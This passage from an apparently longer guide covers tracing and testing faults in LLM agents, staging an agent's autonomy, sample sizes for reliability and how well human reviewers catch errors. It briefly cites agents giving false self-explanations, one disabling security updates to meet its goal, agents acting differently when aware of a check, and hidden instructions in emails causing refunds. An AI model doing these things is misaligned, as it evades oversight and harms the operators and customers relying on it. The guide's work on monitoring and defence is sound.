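The claim that adding agents makes faults harder to trace is therefore still an assumption. Testing it would require running the same tasks, with the same faults, in systems that differ only in the number of agents. Methods for inserting faults already exist. *Who&When Pro* (2026) created 12,326 failures by replaying the start of successful runs and then inserting an error. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that inserts faults into tool calls and messages between agents. A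 team considering a second agent could plant ten faults in each of the one-agent and two-agent versions of its system and time how long developers take to find them.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

When someone asks an agent to explain a failure, the model produces its answer in a new call, with no log of the computation that led to the earlier choice. Replit's agent explained its failure this way when it reported that it had "panicked". If the harness has compacted the context since the failure, the evidence may also be gone. For example, if `find_order` returned the wrong record, the model may apologise for misreading a number that it read correctly.

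Models also seem to be poor at recognising their own errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's reasoning and presented it word for word as coming from a user, a tool or memory. This raised the rate at which the model explicitly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points.

A model's answer about a failure can also miss information present in its internal activity. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, to find the failing step from the internal activity of seven small models as they read a log. With Qwen 7B, the probe found 47.6% of failing steps in the short logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. The probe had the advantage of training on labelled failures, so it may partly have learned where in a log errors tend to occur. But when the researchers strengthened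 the connection between the parts of the model that located the error and the parts that produced its answer, the accuracy of its answers rose to 30.2%.

The agent's explanation is still useful as a hypothesis. If the agent says it issued a refund because of a confusing email, a developer can change the email and see whether the refund changes.

### Testing a cause by replay

Reading a trace can show that two things happened together, but not that one caused the other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore argue that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should return to the moment before the failure, change only that thing and let the agent continue. The shop can do this in four steps:

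1. **Save the case.** Copy the trace, the original email, the order records and any memory store as they were at the time.
2. **Reproduce the failure.** Run the agent 20 times with the recorded tool results, so that the harness makes no real calls and moves no money. Count the failures.
3. **Change one component.** This could be a tool result, a prompt, the model or a message between agents. Run the agent another 20 times and compare the counts.
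4. **Keep the case.** When the fix works, add the case to the tests that the shop runs before every change.

The number of reruns needed to check a fix depends on how often the failure occurs. If it occurs with probability f, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. A fault that appears in 15% of runs has only a 4% chance of not appearing in 20 runs, so 20 clean runs are good evidence of a fix. For a fault that appears in 5% of runs, that chance is 36%, and the shop would need 59 clean runs to bring it below 5%. Starting each rerun just before the suspected step reduces the computation it needs.

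Recorded results work only while the agent makes the same calls as in the original run. If it requests an order it didn't look up in that run, the harness should stop and report the missing result. The developer can then add the order record from the date of the original run.

Before replaying a run, a developer can correct an error in the context, attribute the same text to a different source, or insert an error into a successful run. Replacing a passage with neutral text of the same length tests whether its content mattered or only its length. The replay must start before any action that the change would have prevented. If the agent has already paid a refund because of an error in its context, correcting the error afterwards creates a situation that could never have occurred.

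Even a careful replay can differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored it several times. Tools in the environment failed at random, and the saved copies didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. Saving that position too removed every difference. The final result was the same in all cases, so comparing outcomes alone would not have revealed the problem.

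This test involved no language model. A model on a supplier's servers may give different outputs for identical inputs, so the shop has to compare failure rates instead of single runs.

### A wrong refund with one agent and with three

Suppose a customer has two orders, each with a lamp. The customer writes that the lamp in order 5214 arrived broken, then crosses out the number and types 5182 after it. `read_email` converts the email to plain text, which removes the strikethrough from 5214. The refund agent looks up order 5214 and refunds its €60 lamp instead of the €40 lamp in 5182. All the checks in code pass, because both orders belong to the customer and arrived within 30 days.

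When the developer asks for an explanation, the agent says it overlooked the second number. The trace shows that the model received both numbers, with nothing marking which was right. The developer reruns the agent 20 times with the recorded text, and it refunds order 5214 in 12 of the runs. The developer then deletes the crossed-out number, 5214, from the text. The first rerun stops because the trace has no record for order 5182, so the developer adds one. The agent then refunds 5182 in all 20 runs. With the original text and a newer model, the agent still refunds 5214 in 11 of 20 runs, so the developer fixes `read_email` instead of changing the model.

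Now suppose the shop had divided the work among three agents. The intake agent reads the email and reports a broken lamp with "orders 5214 and 5182". The orders agent finds that both orders qualify and passes on the first. The payment agent refunds it. The developer now has three contexts and two handoffs to examine, and replays each agent separately:

| Agent | What goes wrong | With the recorded input | With a corrected input |
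|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reports both orders | 20 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 |
| Orders | Passes on 5214 | 13 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 |
| Payment | Refunds 5214 | 20 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 |

This takes 120 runs, compared with 60 for the single agent. A correction before any one of the three agents would have prevented the wrong refund, so people could reasonably blame different steps. The earliest correction is again to the email's text. But the orders agent should also have noticed that one broken lamp can't come from two orders, so the developer adds a rule that sends such cases to staff.

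In both versions, the new test should pass on a refund for 5182 or a transfer to staff, and fail on any payment for 5214. It shouldn't require a particular sequence of calls, since several may lead to the right result. The shop can replace the customer's name and address with invented ones, and add variants in which the customer crosses out a product or a date instead. With three agents, the shop also needs a test for each handoff, because a test of the whole system wouldn't show which agent had changed. The tests must start from the original formatted email, because the recorded text already contains the fault and would bypass the repaired `read_email`.

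## Extending an agent's tasks and access in stages

Replaying a wrong refund can show that a fix works for that fault, but not how often the agent will fail on untested emails. To find that out, the shop has to run the agent on more cases, and some mistakes may cost money. Releasing the agent in stages keeps those costs low until the shop has enough evidence to give it more tasks or access.

### Five stages and the way back

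| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Works on old cases with simulated tools | Few enough errors on cases the developers didn't use to build it | A serious error, after which developers fix the fault and test on fresh cases |
| Observation | Receives real cases but only records what it would have done | Correct decisions on current cases | A kind of case that the test data lacked |
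| Proposals | Proposes actions for a person to approve | Proposals that were correct before anyone changed them | Too many wrong proposals, or reviewers who miss errors |
| Limited action | Acts alone within fixed limits | Few errors in checks of completed actions | A breach of a limit, or more errors than the operator tolerates |
| Wider remit | Gets higher limits or new tasks | The same evidence again for each extension | Any of the events above, or a change of model, tool or permission |

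Developers often call the observation stage shadow mode. The agent handles current cases at no risk because nobody receives its replies, but this also means developers can't learn how customers would respond to them. Supervision has to continue after the early stages, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, because tests can't cover everything an agent might do.

### What the five-country guidance recommends

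In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised organisations to increase agents' access and autonomy in phases, using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend an agent's scope and when to reduce it. They also advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to consider whether simplifying or dropping a repetitive task would be safer than automating it.

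The guidance sorts the risks into five groups:

| Risk group | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits a procurement agent's power to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permission checks from start-up, and an attacker gets from there to billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts |
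| Structural | Agents keep handing unclear subtasks to each other, then accept invented results as true |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it |

According to the agencies, complexity adds to these risks because every tool, data source and memory store gives attackers another way in, and an error in one component can spread to others. They also warn that fragmented logs and long chains of delegation can hide the cause of a wrong action. Organisations should therefore decide in advance who owns the risk and who is responsible for errors. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

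This guidance is expert advice, and the agencies didn't compare organisations that extended access slowly with others that extended it quickly. It also leaves organisations to judge what counts as low-risk, based on the likelihood, impact and reversibility of an error. A €40 refund is small, but the refund agent also reads customers' names and addresses, which a strict reader of the guidance would call sensitive.

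### The case for moving faster

Waiting to extend an agent's tasks and access also has drawbacks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) adds that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once agents work for hours or in parallel.

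In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode, an automated check replaces most requests for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business users who adopted it complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code). Anthropic staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses it.

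Anthropic benefits when customers use its agents more, and the developers who chose auto mode may already have been more productive. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where tests can catch a mistake before release. Anthropic acknowledges that people may be slower to give agents autonomy in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. Its study also cites an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours with a 50% success rate, which would be too low for payments.

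The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the agencies want approval only for high-impact actions, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. But the agencies would put containment ahead of efficiency until security standards mature. The shop can expect an agent with a more capable model to pass each stage sooner, but it still needs the measurements, which may take only a couple of weeks per stage.

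### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose each run has a probability p of causing a wrong refund, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no wrong refunds in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula that shows how many reruns a fix needs. If that chance is below 5%, the shop can rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence. The number of clean runs this takes is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

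No failures in 300 runs therefore supports a failure rate below about 1%, and supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000. If failures do occur, the shop needs more runs to support the same claim. These figures are rounded up:

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs with no failures | Runs with one failure | Runs with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 | 125 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |

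A lower confidence level requires fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that ruling out a 5% failure rate with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, or 105 runs with two failures.

Short trials show much less about an agent's reliability than people tend to assume. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Some trials are also inconclusive. In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), an agent has to succeed at least 85% of the time, but after 50 runs the plausible range for its success rate starts at 78.9%, so the developer needs more runs.

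The shop should set the number of runs and the permitted failures before it starts. If it restarts the count after every failure and waits for a clean streak, a poor agent will eventually pass. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a 5% failure rate needs 392 approvals on average to produce 59 clean ones in a row. A strict test can also fail a good agent. One that makes a mistake in 0.1% of payments has a 26% chance of failing a test that allows no mistakes in 300. If the shop instead allows one mistake in 475, this agent passes about 92% of the time, and a pass still rules out a failure rate of 1%.

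The runs also have to be independent and representative. Running 30 emails ten times each gives 300 runs, but little evidence of how the agent would handle a new email. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI developers count different things when they report zero or near-zero failures. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. For the refund agent, the relevant count is payments, because an agent that passes every email to staff would never make a wrong payment.

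A low failure rate per payment can still produce regular failures. If the agent pays 30 refunds a day and 1% are wrong, the shop has a 26% chance of at least one wrong refund each day. At €40 each, the average loss is 30 × 0.01 × €40 = €12 a day. The shop might accept that to save two and a half hours of staff time, but it wouldn't accept a 1% chance of deleting the order database. Destructive commands can cause permanent losses, and Taneja and Weber, whose company develops a system that controls agents' actions, never let an agent run them unattended, however good its record.

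### When old evidence stops applying

All these figures apply only to the system the shop tested. A new model may misread emails that the old one understood, and suppliers can update a model without changing its name. A new tool can cause errors in existing tasks. A new permission may leave the error rate unchanged but make each error more damaging, or allow a kind of harm that wasn't possible before.

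Operators can still use old traces to answer some questions about a changed system. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where an operator adds a stricter check on an agent's actions. If the new check would have allowed every action in an old run, that run still counts as evidence. If it would have ended the run, the trace shows what the agent had done up to that point. But if the check refuses an action and lets the agent try again, no old trace shows what the agent would do next.

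Zhao and colleagues studied two new checks that would refuse some of an agent's actions, using agents that ran commands in an isolated environment. A log of 7,200 runs wasn't enough to decide whether either check was acceptable. They then restored the saved state at each point where a check would have refused an action, and let the agent continue from there. This led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many agent calls. The method assumes that nothing else has changed and that the agent hasn't been told about the check, since an agent that knows about it may act differently.

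A new model can act differently from the old one at any step, so the old model's runs are much weaker evidence of how the new one will behave. The shop can run both models on the same saved cases, with the same simulated faults, and look at the cases where only one of them fails. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses such paired comparisons for agents that manage computer networks, because they are more direct than comparing two average failure rates.

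### What reviewers catch

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that 74% of the systems in Pan's survey of deployed agents rely mainly on human evaluation, and that most stop for a person within ten steps. These checks protect the operator only if the reviewers notice the agent's mistakes.

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid professional testers, the researchers replaced one approval request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

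The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own data. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But the decline within sessions fits the explanation that frequent requests wear down attention, and so do records of ordinary use. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. These figures suggest that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with a stream of small ones. They don't measure how many errors users miss, since most single actions are probably safe and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

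Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a slower change among 400 people who reviewed agents' code on GitHub. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. The agents' code may have improved enough to justify some of the extra approvals, but the researchers did not measure its quality directly. But a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the calendar date did, which is hard to explain by better code alone.

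Hidden errors are hard to find even for people who are trying. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's solutions passed the available tests but broke one of the written requirements. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People who succeeded spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't.

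Feedback may help people fix hidden defects. The share that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw the results of their first three tasks, though practice could also explain this. A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between.

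A better display doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. In an earlier test, one participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping basket when the browser showed two. The shop's reviewers should therefore see the customer's email and the order record as well as the agent's account of them.

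These experiments are small or use artificial tasks, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds in most research on overseeing AI. None of them involved refunds, so the shop has to measure how well its own reviewers perform.

### Users' confidence and the agent's reliability

Users give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

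That is a plausible reading, but the study measures how much users trust the agent, not whether that trust is warranted. The data don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments or how many errors users missed. People who had bad results may also have stopped using the product before their 750th session.

People's stated confidence is a poor substitute for measuring reliability. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants left a hidden defect in place in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. With the new screen that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, people who missed an error were more confident than before that the agent was correct. The shop should therefore count the wrong refunds even if its staff say after a month that they trust the refund agent.

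### Which actions deserve a check

Because people's attention is limited, developers require human approval only for certain actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of control in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Microsoft argues that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. This could remove most approval requests. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls its models make for outside developers are irreversible, though Claude classified the calls.

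Sending uncertain cases to people works only if the system can tell which cases are uncertain. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of medical records. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5%. Reaching 76% reliability with human help required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The researchers chose the rule for sending cases to people on one set of audits and tested it on another. The shop should do the same, because a rule nearly always looks better on the cases used to choose it.

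A simple calculation shows when a check is worth its cost. If an action goes wrong with probability p, reviewers catch a share d of the errors, an error costs L and a review costs c, the check pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong, reviewers catch half of the errors and each review costs €2 in staff time. Review is worthwhile for refunds above €2 / (0.01 × 0.5) = €400. This assumes that large refunds are wrong as rarely as small ones, which is doubtful because dishonest customers have more to gain from large refunds. Requiring approval above €100 is therefore sensible until the shop has measured the error rate for larger sums.

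### Taking the refund agent through the stages

Suppose the shop gets 40 refund emails every working day, and the agent would pay 30 of them. Collecting evidence on 300 payments would take ten working days, and on 3,000 about five months. The shop wants to rule out a 1% rate of wrong refunds, so it decides in advance to accept no wrong refunds in 300 payments.

The agent can't pay anything while it runs on test data. The developers build it with one set of old emails and reserve another set large enough to include 300 payments. They also test timeouts, hidden instructions and crossed-out order numbers, but don't count these tests among the 300 because such cases are much rarer in ordinary email. If the agent gets a refund wrong on the reserved emails, the developers fix the fault and reserve a new set.

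During the observation stage, the agent reads real emails and orders, but `issue_refund` and `send_reply` record its requests without carrying them out. Staff handle the same cases without seeing the agent's decisions, and a second staff member settles any disagreements. If customers have started sending photographs of broken lamps, which the old emails lacked, the agent goes back to test data with the new cases added.

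At the proposal stage, the agent proposes refunds of up to €100, and staff must approve each one. The harness replaces about one proposal in 20 with a deliberate error, such as a refund for the wrong order, and never pays it even if the reviewer approves. Reviewers therefore see about 15 planted errors alongside 300 genuine proposals. If they catch 12 of the 15, they miss roughly a fifth of errors, so finding no errors in the 300 genuine proposals rules out a failure rate above about 1.25%, rather than above 1%. If they catch fewer than 12, the shop gives each reviewer fewer cases and repeats the stage.

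A proposal that a reviewer corrects counts as the agent's failure, even though the customer gets the right amount. Taneja and Weber warn that a record of approved actions measures the agent and its reviewer together, and the reviewer won't be there at the next stage. If staff find three wrong proposals among the 300, the agent returns to observation. If they find one or two, it stays at this stage while the developers fix the cause, and the count starts again with new cases.

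The agent then acts alone within half the limits in its permission table: €50 per refund, €250 an hour and €750 a day. Larger refunds still need approval. Staff check every payment the next morning until they have checked 300, and after that a random fifth. If three refunds in a block of 300 checked payments are wrong, the agent goes back to only proposing refunds. An agent with a true error rate of 0.3% would trigger this rule by chance in about 6% of blocks, and one with a rate of 3% in about 99%.

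Some events should stop payments the first time they happen. These include a payment above a limit, a reply that contains another customer's data, and a hidden instruction that leads to a refund. The harness then disables `issue_refund` and sends all cases to staff, and the agent returns to test data. Code can trigger the stop when a payment exceeds the limit, but staff also need a switch to trigger it themselves. Claude Code has a milder automatic rule. Anthropic says it goes back to asking for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

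If the agent makes no wrong refunds in its first 300 payments, the shop can raise the limits to the full amounts in the permission table. At first, staff should again check every refund between €50 and €100, because the agent has never paid refunds of that size without approval. Refunds above €100 still go to staff.

Arranging returns is a new task, so it starts again with test data. The existing version can keep paying refunds while a second version, with the `create_return` tool, goes through testing and observation. The second version also has to repeat the refund tests before it replaces the first.
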